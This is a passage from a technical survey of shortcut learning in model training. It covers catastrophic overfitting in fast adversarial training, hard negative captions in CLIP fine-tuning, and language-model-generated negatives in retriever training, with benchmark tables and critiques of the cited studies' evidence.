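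He and colleagues also found that one classifier relied on a single first-layer channel to detect the label in the perturbation. The layer had 64 channels, each of which detects a different pattern in the image. Removing the channel whose output varied most cut accuracy on FGSM images from 99.3% to 13.0% but changed clean accuracy by only 0.4 points. When training continued without the channel, the classifier regained some robustness to PGD for a while and then collapsed again. In a larger network, the effect was less specific to FGSM images. Removing one channel lowered accuracy by 92.4 points on FGSM images and 10.4 points on clean ones.

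Multi-step training can also fail if each step is large. With a maximum perturbation of 16 and steps of 12 or more, classifiers collapsed however many steps the attack took.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide further support in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*. They compare the perturbations to the triggers in a backdoor attack, where someone plants a pattern in the training data that later controls the model's answer. To test the idea, they kept a running average of the perturbations for each class and added a term to the loss that pushed new perturbations away from their class's average. With this term, a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with perturbations of size 16 did not collapse and ended with 34% accuracy against ten-step PGD, compared with 0% without it.

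However, the shared pattern can only have been a small part of each perturbation, because the classes overlapped almost completely when Zhao and colleagues compared whole perturbations in collapsed classifiers. *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) nonetheless found that the label information could transfer. After a collapse, adding perturbations from certain images to others made the classifier much more likely to choose the intended label.

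### The local-linearity account

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, explain the collapse without assuming that the classifier infers the label from the perturbation. FGSM finds a damaging perturbation only if the loss is roughly linear around the image, so that the gradient stays about the same a short distance away. If the loss becomes sharply curved, FGSM produces a harmless perturbation instead. The classifier then trains on images that are no harder than clean ones and loses its robustness, and a multi-step attack can still find damaging perturbations.

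Their remedy, GradAlign, penalises differences between the gradients at an image and at a random nearby point. It prevented catastrophic overfitting and produced more robust classifiers than other fast methods, but the extra gradient calculations slowed training. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) reduces the method to adding random noise to the image, and also attributes the benefit to better local linearity.

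He and colleagues object that a meaningless perturbation would not explain why collapsed classifiers can do badly on clean images. Their own results raise another problem for the linearity account. If the perturbation did nothing, accuracy should be about the same on FGSM and clean images, but their collapsed classifier scored 99.3% on FGSM images and 75.9% on clean ones. Other collapses fit the account better. One of Zhao and colleagues' classifiers, trained with random starting points, scored 76.6% on FGSM images and 80.8% on clean ones. The training method may therefore affect whether a collapsed classifier uses the perturbation or is mostly unaffected by it.

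The order of events also suggests that both accounts are partly right. Pan found that the direction of the training attack matched that of a PGD attack less and less closely over 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell, as the linearity account would predict. In He and colleagues' experiments, the classifier's tendency to answer with the random label kept growing after the collapse. Curvature may therefore start the failure and make a shortcut available, which the classifier then learns to use. No experiment has tracked both measures through the same collapse closely enough to confirm this.

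A successful remedy is weak evidence for the theory behind it, because remedies based on quite different theories work. Zhao and colleagues also prevented the collapse by penalising unusually large weights, without mentioning labels or gradients. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) describes the collapse in another way, with the classifier almost completely forgetting features that several classes share.

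### Remedies and results in 2025 and 2026

Most remedies make the attack less predictable or make the classifier respond more consistently. Random starting points are of the first kind, but He and colleagues' classifier collapsed at perturbation size 16 even when they used a seven-step PGD attack to choose the starting point. Xie and colleagues took the second approach by adding one three-step PGD image to each batch and penalising differences between the classifier's outputs on that image and on its FGSM version.

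*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than twenty methods using the same networks and training settings. The table gives accuracy at perturbation size 8 under AutoAttack, a demanding combination of several attacks, with training times for CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet are harder datasets with more classes. NuAT penalises inconsistent outputs, and LIET is Pan, Tang and colleagues' method of removing label information. The last row shows a newer method from Pan.

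| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 117 |
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% | 33 |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% | 49 |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 43 |
| Pan's method | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% | 63 |

Plain FGSM avoids a score near zero partly because the benchmark keeps the version of each classifier that did best against PGD on separate validation images. At this perturbation size, the best fast methods now match multi-step training in about half the time or less, although NuAT's results show that a method that works on one dataset may not work on another.

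Pan's method tracks accuracy against PGD on validation images and resets the weights to their running average if it falls more than 8 points below its best. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset and none of the four did with it, but Pan calculates that, with so few runs, the true collapse rate with the reset could still be as high as 53%. Checking against a second attack can also fail. In one run, accuracy against PGD stayed high on the validation images while robustness on the test images disappeared.

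Larger perturbations remain difficult to defend against. In Zhao and colleagues' tests at size 16, GradAlign collapsed in all three runs. Their penalty on unusual weights prevented the collapse, but the resulting classifiers were only about 16% or 22% accurate under AutoAttack, depending on the base method. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy on clean images also falls further as perturbations grow.

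The existing remedies also don't work against every kind of attack. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against l₀ Bounded Perturbations*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) studied attacks that can alter only a limited number of pixels. Fast training methods designed for other attacks did not properly prevent catastrophic overfitting in this setting. They trace the overfitting to the one-step attack choosing the wrong pixels.

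## Image captions: training that teaches a model to detect edits

Adversarial training alters a photograph and keeps its label. Developers who work on image captions instead edit a correct caption until it no longer fits its picture, then train a model to reject it. These edited captions are hard synthetic negatives because a wrong caption may differ from the right one by a single word.

### How CLIP matches pictures and captions

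Most of this research concerns CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. The match score s(i, c) between image i and caption c is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. CLIP trains on batches of pictures with their captions. Leaving out a scaling constant, the loss for picture i with its own caption cᵢ is

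−log [ exp s(i, cᵢ) / Σⱼ exp s(i, cⱼ) ],

where the sum covers every caption in the batch. A similar term compares each caption with every picture.

The other captions in the batch serve as negatives, but they are easy ones because they usually describe unrelated scenes. CLIP can pick out "the horse is eating the grass" from captions about kitchens and trains just by detecting a horse and some grass. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) shuffled the words of captions in two standard collections and found that most models still matched the captions to pictures nearly as well.

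They also built ARO, a benchmark of more than 50,000 questions about relations, attributes and word order. CLIP was right 63% of the time when choosing between captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse", where chance is 50%. It scored 62% when the edit swapped two objects' attributes.

CLIP's image and text embeddings both contain some of the missing information, but the match score between them barely reflects it. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) trained simple classifiers to name the colour of a given object in a scene with two objects. The classifiers were 96% accurate from the image embedding alone and 100% accurate from the text embedding alone, with chance at 12%. But when CLIP had to choose between a caption with the right colours and one with the colours swapped,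 it was right only 56% of the time, with chance at 50%.

### NegCLIP and its successors

Yuksekgonul and colleagues proposed NegCLIP as a remedy. A program swapped two nouns, adjectives, verbs or phrases in each caption, and the edited captions joined the batch as extra negatives, which doubled the number of captions in the loss's sum. They also added similar-looking photographs to each batch. After fine-tuning (further training) on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, the score on relations rose from 63% to 81% and the score on attributes from 62% to 71%. When the model had to tell a COCO caption from four reordered versions of it, accuracy rose from 46% to 86%.

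Two later methods, SVLC and DAC, replace words using a lookup table or a language model. DAC also gives the model richer correct captions, which come from a language model in DAC-LLM and from descriptions of parts of the picture in DAC-SAM. Peleg, Singh and Hein (2025), in *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning*, explain that both methods add a separate loss term, which compares a correct caption c only with its own edited copy c⁻:

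−log [ exp s(i, c) / (exp s(i, c) + exp s(i, c⁻)) ].

A model can reduce this term by working out what the picture shows, or by recognising which caption somebody has edited.

### Tests that a model could pass without the picture

Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, found that the benchmarks also had artifacts. Some false captions, such as "the grass is eating the horse", are implausible enough to rule out without seeing the image. They took two text-only models, one that rates how plausible a sentence is and one that checks grammar, and had each choose the caption it scored higher. These models beat the best CLIP models on nine of ten existing benchmark tasks.

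The replacement benchmark, SugarCrepe, uses fluent and sensible wrong captions written by ChatGPT. People removed any that were still true of the picture. Examples were then selected so that the plausibility and grammar scores favoured wrong captions as often as right ones, and by as much.

They also compared models fine-tuned on COCO with and without edited captions. The "rule-made" tests below use edits from programs behind earlier benchmarks.

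| Negatives in fine-tuning | Rule-made replacements | SugarCrepe replacements | Rule-made swaps | SugarCrepe swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 84.8% | 68.8% | 70.8% |
| Replacements | 94.5% | 88.3% | 90.0% | 74.9% |
| Swaps | 82.9% | 85.5% | 94.5% | 76.2% |

Training on replacements raised scores by 17 points on the rule-made replacements but by fewer than 4 on SugarCrepe's. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the models had mostly learned to exploit artifacts. A third model, trained on captions with an inserted "no" or "not", scored 99.5% on captions edited that way. In that test, the caption with a negation was always the wrong one, so SugarCrepe leaves negations out.

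As with SWAG, filtering left artifacts in SugarCrepe that other models could find. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) trained a captioning model and tested it without the pictures. It averaged 82.4% on SugarCrepe, compared with 72.9% for CLIP. It scored at least 97% where the wrong caption had an extra object or attribute, and those captions also tended to be longer. It did much worse than CLIP on replaced objects (71.6% against 90.9%), so parts of the benchmark do require the picture.

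### Hard positives

Even a benchmark without such artifacts has a gap if every edited caption in it is wrong. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, therefore added hard positives, captions edited in the same ways but still true. For one picture of brown grass, the match scores were:

| Caption | CLIP | Fine-tuned on hard negatives | Fine-tuned on hard negatives and hard positives |
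|---|---|---|---|
| "brown grass" (original) | 0.236 | 0.152 | 0.240 |
| "blue grass" (hard negative) | 0.240 | 0.143 | 0.231 |
| "chestnut grass" (hard positive) | 0.249 | 0.134 | 0.241 |

CLIP scored the false caption above the original. Fine-tuning on hard negatives corrected that mistake but put the true edited caption last.

Two test sets follow this design. The replacement set combines existing hard negatives with synonyms written for 14 common relations and 24 common attributes, which gave 27,443 hard positives. The swap set, which is based on ARO, has 28,748. Its hard negatives swap the attributes of two objects, so "the crouched cat and the open door" becomes "the open cat and the crouched door". Its hard positives swap the whole phrases, giving "the open door and the crouched cat".

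To pass the old test, a model only has to score the original caption higher than the hard negative. Augmented accuracy is the share of pictures for which both correct captions, the original and the hard positive, outscore the hard negative. Brittleness is the share for which the hard negative scores between the two. Random scores would give 33.3% on both measures. People reached 97% augmented accuracy on replacements and 100% on swaps.

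On replacements, DAC-LLM scored 87.6% on the old test and unmodified CLIP scored 61.6%. When hard positives were also counted, the scores fell to 48.9% and 46.8%, which cut DAC-LLM's lead from 26.0 percentage points to 2.1. DAC-LLM was also more brittle, with a brittleness of 40.1% compared with CLIP's 23.2%.

### Why detecting an edit is enough

Kamath and colleagues argue that this results from the training data. If a model sees only original captions and hard negatives, every edit it meets turns a correct caption into a wrong one, and the loss penalises it whenever an edited caption scores well. The model can then fit the data by checking whether a caption roughly suits the picture and whether it looks like an original. It doesn't have to learn which edits change the meaning, because every edit in its training data does.

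The argument proves that detecting edits is enough to pass the old test, but not that any model has learned to do so. A useful baseline is a model that always puts the original caption first and orders the two edited ones at random. It would score 100% on the old test, 50% on augmented accuracy and 50% on brittleness, so it would beat CLIP's augmented accuracy on replacements without understanding the edits.

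The next table compares this imaginary model with the real ones on replacements. CREPE-Replace is a version of NegCLIP trained on replacements. The last column shows how often the hard positive outscored the hard negative, which can be calculated from the other three columns if no scores tie. Both of those captions are edited, so detecting edits doesn't help.

| Model | Old test | Augmented accuracy | Brittleness | Hard positive beats hard negative |
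|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary edit detector | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| CLIP | 61.6% | 46.8% | 23.2% | 55% |
| NegCLIP | 68.6% | 52.1% | 21.5% | 57% |
| CREPE-Replace | 73.7% | 53.9% | 23.9% | 58% |
| SVLC | 76.6% | 44.5% | 39.9% | 52% |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6% | 48.9% | 40.1% | 50% |

DAC-LLM comes close to the imaginary detector. When both captions were edited, it chose the right one about half the time, which is worse than CLIP. In nearly all its brittle cases, it ranked the original caption first, the hard negative second and the hard positive last. CLIP's brittle cases were more mixed, and in over a third of them it ranked the original last.

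Some of the hard positives are odd English, such as "ebony socks" and "ingesting woman", and the wording might lower a model's scores for them. But CLIP's average score was only 0.005 lower for hard positives than for originals, while DAC-LLM's was 0.029 lower. If odd wording caused these drops, fine-tuning made the model much more sensitive to it.

### Where the evidence is weaker

Kamath and colleagues make a claim about hard-negative training in general, but their results support a narrower one. The falls they report, of up to 38.7 points, are differences between a model's own old and augmented scores, not losses relative to CLIP. Of the seven earlier fine-tuned models they tested, five beat CLIP's augmented accuracy on replacements and six beat it on swaps.

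Brittleness rose in ten of fourteen comparisons, often by only a few points, though Kamath and colleagues write that it increased in almost all cases. The large increases were all on replacements and came from four models that share a method of making negatives: SVLC, DAC-LLM, DAC-SAM and a version of SVLC that also trained on paraphrases. Kamath and colleagues' own model, which followed SVLC's training procedure with negatives from a different program, had a brittleness of 21.0%, slightly below CLIP's. The separate loss term therefore can't be the whole explanation. The generator may be responsible, but the training captions differed too.

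The figures for swaps fit the edit-detection account poorly. By the same arithmetic, CLIP preferred the hard positive to the hard negative about 60% of the time, while DAC-LLM and SVLC did so about 72% of the time. DAC-LLM and SVLC had learned something that helped them distinguish swaps that keep a caption's meaning from swaps that change it. They may have done this without using the image, since "the open cat" sounds wrong whatever the picture shows.

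As further evidence that models learn to detect edits, Kamath and colleagues report that oversensitivity carries over from one type of edit to the other, but the effect is small at best. Models trained on replacements had an average brittleness of 23.2% on swaps, compared with 21.7% for CLIP, and two of the five were below CLIP. Models trained on swaps showed no increase on replacements, averaging 20.7% compared with CLIP's 23.2%.

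Their account of paraphrases also conflicts with their results. They say that adding paraphrases to SVLC's training significantly increased oversensitivity, but brittleness fell from 39.9% to 29.8% on replacements and rose only from 20.8% to 22.8% on swaps. Paraphrases still weren't a good remedy, because augmented accuracy hardly changed on replacements and dropped from 61.6% to 45.4% on swaps.

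### Training on hard positives as well

One remedy for a model that has never seen a harmless edit is to train it on some. Kamath and colleagues used the language model Llama 2 to reword COCO captions without changing their meaning. They then fine-tuned CLIP on 591,753 original captions, each paired with one of these hard positives and one hard negative.

Adding hard positives to the training raised augmented accuracy on replacements from 55.7% to 58.0% and reduced brittleness from 21.0% to 16.9%. The hard positive scored higher than the hard negative about 64% of the time, up from about 59%. On swaps, augmented accuracy rose by less than one point. The improvement on replacements came entirely from attributes, where augmented accuracy rose from 60.8% to 67.7%. On relations it fell from 52.6% to 51.9%. Llama 2 had tended to reword objects and attributes and leave relations unchanged, but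 adding more reworded relations made no significant difference.

This remedy could also teach a shortcut, because a language model wrote the hard positives and a rule-based program wrote the hard negatives. For instance, Llama 2 often corrected grammatical mistakes as it reworded captions, so the trained model could learn to associate clean grammar with harmless edits. Such a cue is unlikely to explain the gains, because the test captions came from other sources.

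Training on hard positives without hard negatives caused the opposite error. Kamath and colleagues say the resulting model learned that edits never change the meaning. Its brittleness on replacements was only 15.8%, but it scored 58.5% on the old test, below CLIP. It ranked the hard negative above both correct captions in about a third of cases, so low brittleness is a good result only when accuracy is also high.

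Tolerance of harmless edits didn't carry over reliably from one type to the other. A model trained on both labels but only on replacements had a brittleness of 26.5% on swaps, worse than CLIP's 21.7%. One trained only on swaps reached 51.6% augmented accuracy on replacements, compared with 58.0% for a model trained on both types. Developers apparently need hard positives for each kind of edit they care about, much as a safety filter needs harmless prompts written in the style of attacks.

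### Later tests and methods

DAC's problem also appears on a second benchmark, SugarCrepe++. Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues (2024), in *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset*, added a second correct caption to 4,757 SugarCrepe examples. A language model wrote these captions in different words, and people corrected them. A model succeeds only if both correct captions outscore the wrong one. When Peleg and colleagues compared the two benchmarks on replacements, DAC-LLM scored 89.4% on SugarCrepe and 53.7% on SugarCrepe++, whereas CLIP scored 80.0% and 69.5%. DAC-LLM was thus worse than CLIP at recognising that two differently worded captions were both true. NegCLIP scored higher than CLIP on both benchmarks, with 85.4% and 70.5%, although Dumpala and colleagues found that it fell below CLIP on replaced relations.

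Peleg and colleagues' method, CLIC, places two unrelated photographs side by side and joins a sentence about each to form a caption. It creates the hard negative by swapping a word in one sentence with a word in the other. One of the four correct captions has the same sentences in reverse order, so a reordered caption isn't always wrong. Adding the hard negative alone improved results on SugarCrepe but not on SugarCrepe++. SugarCrepe++ scores rose significantly only when they added more correct captions and trained the model to give the two sentence orders similar embeddings. One version of CLIC scored 76.0% on SugarCrepe++ replacements and 61.5% on swaps, compared with 69.5% and 45.7% for CLIP.

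*Enhancing Compositional Reasoning in CLIP via Reconstruction and Alignment of Text Descriptions* (2025) similarly reports that when training included reconstructing the original caption from its embedding, the embeddings of two correct captions for the same picture steadily drifted apart. Reconstructing an alternative correct caption instead kept them closer together and still separated them from the embeddings of wrong captions.

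Better hard negatives don't remove the shortcut by themselves. *Decoupled Global-Local Alignment for Improving Compositional Understanding* (2025) describes about two million negatives generated by a language model, with prompts designed to avoid edits that leave a caption true. Those prompts prevent labelling mistakes, but they also make an edit a more reliable sign that a caption is wrong.

Another approach is to make the correct captions with the same generator as the incorrect ones. *HNC* (Dönmez, Tilli and colleagues, 2023) used a program to fill in the same templates for both, choosing false details that matched the word frequencies of the correct captions, so recognising the program's style would not reveal the label. Training on this data raised two older models' scores from about 48% to 66% and 68% on similar captions written by people, where chance was 50%. On VALSE, a benchmark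 of other linguistic skills, the models reached only 53% and 54%.

Some failures may come more from the match score than from the negatives. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested searches for pictures without a given object, using queries of the form "no X". CLIP ranked a picture without the object above one with it only 11.2% of the time. Five fine-tuned versions scored between 9.3% and 19.0%, with NegCLIP the lowest. Alshehri and colleagues argue that the score roughly averages the evidence for whatever a query mentions, so more training on negated captions targets the wrong problem. When they used CLIP only to estimate whether the object was present, and reversed that estimate outside the model, the ranking was correct 88.7% of the time.

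Researchers have also turned to models that generate text. *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (2026) reports that a method called SCRAMBLe trained one such model to prefer correct captions to hard negatives from a language model. The trained model scored 54.8% on Winoground, where a model must match two pictures to two captions made of the same words. A method that adds structured reasoning when the model answers, without retraining it, scored 66.0%, though its success depends on starting with a capable model.

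## Search models trained on irrelevant passages written by a language model

A search model, or retriever, matches a query to passages of text, much as CLIP matches a picture to captions. If the relevant passages come from a real document collection and a language model wrote the irrelevant ones, the retriever can lower its loss by separating real text from machine-written text.

### The InfoNCE loss

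A retriever computes the match score s(q, d) from the embeddings of a query q and a passage d, as CLIP does for a picture and a caption. The usual training loss, called InfoNCE, also has the same form as CLIP's:

L = −log [ exp(s(q, d⁺)/τ) / ( exp(s(q, d⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(s(q, d⁻)/τ) ) ],

where d⁺ is a relevant passage and the sum covers the negatives d⁻. The constant τ, called the temperature, controls how much the loss concentrates on the highest-scoring passages. The fraction is the probability the retriever assigns to the relevant passage. Each negative has a probability p(d⁻) too, with its own exponential on top, and differentiating the loss gives

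∂L/∂s(q, d⁻) = p(d⁻)/τ.

Training therefore pushes a negative's score down in proportion to its probability, and a passage that already scores low has almost no effect. Developers therefore look for hard negatives, which are irrelevant passages that score high. Many take the top results of BM25, a formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the query. *Remining Hard Negatives for Generative Pseudo Labeled Domain Adaptation* (2025) notes that this favours exact word matches, and that later methods take the retriever's own top results and refresh them during training. Developers often add in-batch negatives, which are the relevant passages of other queries in the same batch.

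Shao, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found in *ReasonIR* that mining irrelevant passages did not work for questions that require reasoning. Existing retrievers handle such questions poorly, and a passage can help with a question without containing the answer, so more of the passages mined as irrelevant are actually useful.

In *Modular Expert Merging for Biomedical Retrieval* (2026), GPT-5 receives the query, a relevant passage and a mined negative, and writes a new negative on the same topic. *Boosting Data Utilization for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (2025) uses a language model to discard mined passages that answer the query, and adds generated passages only to bring the total back up to 30.

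### A collapse and a smaller loss

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small general-purpose language model, as a retriever on roughly 9,000 queries from each of four datasets. They paired each query with 15 mined negatives, up to 15 generated ones, or 15 mined and three generated. The table gives NDCG@10, which measures how highly the relevant passages rank in the first ten results, with 100 as a perfect score. CausalNeg is their proposed remedy.

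| Negatives in training | mMARCO-zh | HotpotQA | NQ | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 66.48 | 54.49 | 76.70 | 53.56 |
| Mined | 68.82 | 55.88 | 77.15 | 56.75 |
| Generated | 0.00 | 6.82 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Mined and generated | 69.31 | 55.39 | 74.33 | 53.16 |
| CausalNeg | 71.78 | 57.23 | 78.17 | 59.02 |

Training on generated negatives alone gave scores near zero on three of the four datasets. Adding three generated passages to the mined ones lowered the score on three datasets, by 3.59 points on TriviaQA but only 0.49 on HotpotQA. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much scores vary between training runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

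To find out what was unusual about the generated passages, the researchers embedded all the text for 2,000 mMARCO-zh queries with an existing retriever and clustered the embeddings. About 24% of the generated passages fell into clusters made up only of generated passages. Queries, relevant passages and mined negatives did not form clusters of their own in this way. When the researchers generated the passages three times, 1,085 queries had a passage in such a cluster at least once, but only 281 did every time. The problem therefore came largely from chance in the generation rather than from particular queries.

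The isolated passages differed in content as well as style. A language model judged 88.8% of them to be generic, encyclopedic text, compared with 63.8% of the other generated passages. They more often gave only background, while the others more often named the wrong entity or date. The clusters show that a retriever could have recognised some generated passages, but it might have recognised them by their vagueness.

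### Falling weights and drifting gradients

Zhang and colleagues then followed a retriever as it trained on mined and generated negatives together. In the next table, relative weight is the average probability p(d⁻) of a generated passage divided by that of a mined one. A passage's gradient is the change it contributes to the model's parameters, and relative gradient size is the size of a generated passage's gradient divided by that of a mined one. Alignment is the cosine between the gradients of the relevant and generated passages. It starts out strongly negative because training pulls the relevant passage towards the query and pushes the generated one away.

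| Checkpoint | Relative weight | Relative gradient size | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.34 | – | – |
| 10 | 1.10 | 0.91 | −0.73 |
| 20 | 1.28 | 1.02 | −0.65 |
| 30 | 0.25 | 1.22 | −0.53 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 1.32 | −0.42 |
| 80 | 0.0046 | 1.42 | −0.24 |

At first the generated passages were slightly harder for the retriever to reject than the mined ones, but by checkpoint 80 it had almost no trouble rejecting them. Zhang and colleagues argue that it had learned to recognise their source. They call the later stage gradient drift, in which the generated passages still produce large gradients, but these oppose the relevant passage's gradient less and less. Instead, they increasingly help the retriever separate passages by source. On this account, the generated passages interfere with learning relevance.

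The weight and gradient figures are hard to reconcile. By the derivative above, a negative's effect on the model is its weight, divided by τ, times the gradient of its score. A generated passage with 0.0046 times the weight of a mined one could have 1.42 times the gradient only if its score were about 300 times as sensitive to the model's parameters. More simply, the reported gradient sizes may leave out the weight. In that case, the generated passages had almost no effect by checkpoint 80, and any damage must have happened earlier.

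The paper's later measurements of the same kind of mixture don't match the table either. In them, the relative weight is 0.008 by checkpoint 10, and the relative gradient size is 0.58 at checkpoint 100. The weight collapses in both sets of figures, but the gradient grows only in the table.

### Did the retriever recognise the source?

The falling weight of the generated passages shows that the retriever learned to reject them, but not how. Any negative loses weight once the retriever can reject it, including an off-topic passage rejected for being off-topic. Zhang and colleagues define shortcut learning as any statistical dependence between a negative's source and its score. That definition is too broad, because it would also cover a mixture of random and mined passages, in which the random ones would score lower simply because they are less relevant. The changing alignment is also ambiguous,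 since Zhang and colleagues give no comparable figure for mined passages.

The ranking results are better evidence that the generated passages did harm for some reason other than being easy. Random passages are also easy negatives, but training on them gave scores within about three points of those from mined passages. Adding easy passages to 15 mined ones should also do little harm, but adding the generated passages lowered the TriviaQA score by 3.59 points. This could be because the model learned to recognise generated text, or because some generated passages accidentally answered the query, so training taught the model to rank useful text lower.

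The collapse in generated-only training may also be caused by a lack of real irrelevant passages. When all the negatives in the loss are generated, training doesn't penalise the retriever for giving every real passage a high score for every query. The retriever could then separate its training examples perfectly and still be unable to rank a real collection. This would be a shortcut based on source, or on something like vagueness that differs between the sources, but adding a few real negatives might remove it.

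Zhang and colleagues trained their retriever with SWIFT, whose InfoNCE loss includes in-batch negatives by default, according to its documentation, *Embedding Training*. They do not say whether they kept this setting. If they did, the retriever saw real irrelevant passages in every batch, which would make the collapse much harder to explain.

A direct test would be to have a language model rewrite relevant passages without changing their meaning, then check whether the retriever ranks them lower. Aristombayeva and colleagues used this kind of test on fake news detectors. Zhang and colleagues did not run it, nor did they try the other option of training a classifier to predict a passage's source from the retriever's embeddings.

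### Breaking one requirement at a time

CausalNeg changes both the passages and the loss. A language model first lists the requirements that a passage must meet to answer the query. It then writes negatives that each fail one requirement and meet the rest. If the query asks what an enzyme does, for example, one negative might describe a related enzyme and another might describe the right enzyme's structure instead of its function. The language model also receives three mined passages, with instructions to rewrite them where possible and keep their style and noise.

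These passages were much more like the mined ones. Only 3% fell into clusters of their own, and their average similarity to the query was 0.516, compared with 0.529 for the mined passages and 0.631 for the earlier generated ones. Yet training on them without any mined passages still gave scores of only 0.05 on NQ and 0.00 on TriviaQA, though it reached 34.58 on mMARCO-zh.

The second part of CausalNeg adds a penalty to InfoNCE:

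L_total = L_InfoNCE + λ [ −H + (P − N_g/(N_m + N_g))² ].

P is the generated passages' share of the total probability among the negatives. N_g and N_m are the numbers of generated and mined negatives. With three generated and 15 mined negatives, the squared term pushes P towards one sixth. H is the entropy of the probabilities within the generated group, which measures how evenly they are spread. The penalty adjusts only the generated passages' embeddings, so it leaves the training signal from mined passages unchanged.

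For a single query, H is highest when all the generated passages have the same score. Maximising it therefore pulls their scores together, although Zhang and colleagues say it spreads them across the range. Any reduction in the dependence between source and score probably comes from the squared term, which also directly rewards the retriever for keeping weight on generated passages. The relative weight of 0.80 at checkpoint 10 under CausalNeg, compared with 0.008 without it, is partly a result of that reward, so it can't independently confirm that the shortcut has gone.

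CausalNeg did improve ranking on all four datasets, by 1.90 points on average over mined negatives. On TriviaQA, Zhang and colleagues also tested each part separately:

| Training on TriviaQA | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| Mined negatives only | 56.75 |
| Mined and ordinary generated negatives | 53.16 |
| The same, with the penalty | 57.11 |
| Mined and one-requirement negatives, no penalty | 57.61 |
| Both parts (CausalNeg) | 59.02 |

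Either part alone undid the harm, and using both raised the score 2.27 points above the mined-only score. Using ten generated passages per query instead of three raised the score to 60.65. The new passages differ from the old ones in both content and style, so we can't tell from these results which of the two caused the harm. All these results come from one small model.

### Mixed results elsewhere

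In *Don't Retrieve, Generate*, Sinha (2025) also found that generated negatives did worse than mined ones, but performance did not collapse. Sinha trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on negatives from four larger ones and tested it on ten datasets. The average NDCG@10 was 29.2 with all generated negatives combined, 35.9 with BM25 negatives and 36.6 with negatives that another neural model selected. The loss included in-batch negatives, so the retriever always had some real irrelevant passages to learn from. Mixing generated passages with mined ones usually lowered the average. Sinha suggests that the generated passages were too uniform and too similar to the relevant ones, perhaps close to answering the query.

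Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SyNeg*, found gains using the prompting method that Zhang and colleagues later adopted for their ordinary generated passages. They started with BGE, a model already trained for retrieval:

| Training of BGE | SciFact | FiQA | Quora |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.4 | 45.0 | 88.6 |
| Mined negatives | 81.1 | 42.8 | 88.8 |
| Generated negatives | 77.6 | 41.3 | 85.0 |
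| Both, mixed within each query | 82.4 | 48.2 | 89.3 |

Generated negatives alone helped on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, and did moderate harm on the other two. Li and colleagues attribute the harm to negatives that are too hard and make training unstable, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that the generated passages became too easy. Both explanations could be right for different stages of training, since the relative weight in Zhang and colleagues' first table starts above 1 and then falls sharply. The amount may also matter, as SyNeg worked best with about 0.7 generated negatives per relevant passage, compared with three in Zhang and colleagues' mixture.

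Shao and colleagues trained a retriever with public data, in-batch negatives and generated negatives. In 2025 it set a record on BRIGHT, a benchmark of searches that require reasoning, with an NDCG@10 of 29.9. The language model wrote each negative in a separate step, because asking for the query and the negative together had produced short, easy negatives. The training queries were also new, so the record alone doesn't show how much the negatives contributed. *Negative Matters*, by Pan, Duan and colleagues, also reports gains with generated negatives, introduced in order from coarse to subtle. But they changed how the model builds its embeddings at the same time.

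Another approach is to have the same language model write the relevant passages too. *Beyond Contrastive Learning* (2025) used Llama 3.3 70B to write four passages per query, from perfectly relevant to irrelevant. Trained on these passages with InfoNCE, the retriever averaged 36.8 across 14 datasets, about the same as before training (37.1) and below the 40.9 it reached with real passages. With a different loss that used all four levels of relevance, it averaged 43.2. The retriever could not have used machine style to identify the negatives in this data, so the weak InfoNCE result must have had another cause.

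Using the same model to write both relevant and irrelevant passages does not remove every artifact. Llama tended to put the exact answer in the first sentence of a perfectly relevant passage, so the researchers told it not to in some of the prompts. *Syntriever* (2025) calls for relevant passages that are comprehensive, detailed and entirely accurate, but its prompt for irrelevant ones calls only for plausible, irrelevant content. A search model could therefore still infer the label from length or tone, as could a model trained on preference data whose safe and unsafe answers come from different models.

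### Artifacts in real passages

Real negatives can also contain artifacts. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested retrievers on 14 datasets that pair human-written passages with machine-written versions of the same content. Five retrievers trained on relevance labels favoured the machine-written versions in all 70 comparisons, though some of the differences were not statistically significant.

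They trace this preference to the training data. In MS MARCO, a large search dataset, the passages people marked as relevant were more predictable to a language model than the rest of the collection, as was machine-written text. Predictability alone explains very little, since its correlation with retrieval scores was only about −0.02 to −0.03.

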